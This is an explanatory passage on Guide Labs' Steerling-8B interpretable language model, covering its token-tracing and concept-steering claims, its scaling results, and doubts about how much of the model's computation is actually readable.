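In February 2026 Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion weights. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that the model can trace every token it writes to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform built on a version of the model that follows instructions.

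Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance, because models from different developers also differ in design and data quality. Measuring that reduction requires a comparison with an opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

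Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (11 June 2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased training compute about a thousandfold. This is evidence against the view that language models must become harder to interpret as they become more capable. It doesn't rule out that interpretability reduces capability, because an opaque model could improve at the same rate and stay ahead throughout. The approach also hasn't been shown to match the most capable language models, so it doesn't yet meet Rudin's condition that an interpretable model be accurate enough for people who need those models.

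There is also some doubt about how much of Steerling-8B is readable. A GreaterWrong forum post describes it as a model whose final internal state passes through a sparse autoencoder just before the output. If that is right, people can read the concepts that lead to each word, but not the earlier computation that selected those concepts. The post also warns that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. Users can check for an effect by suppressing a concept and seeing whether the text changes as expected from its label.
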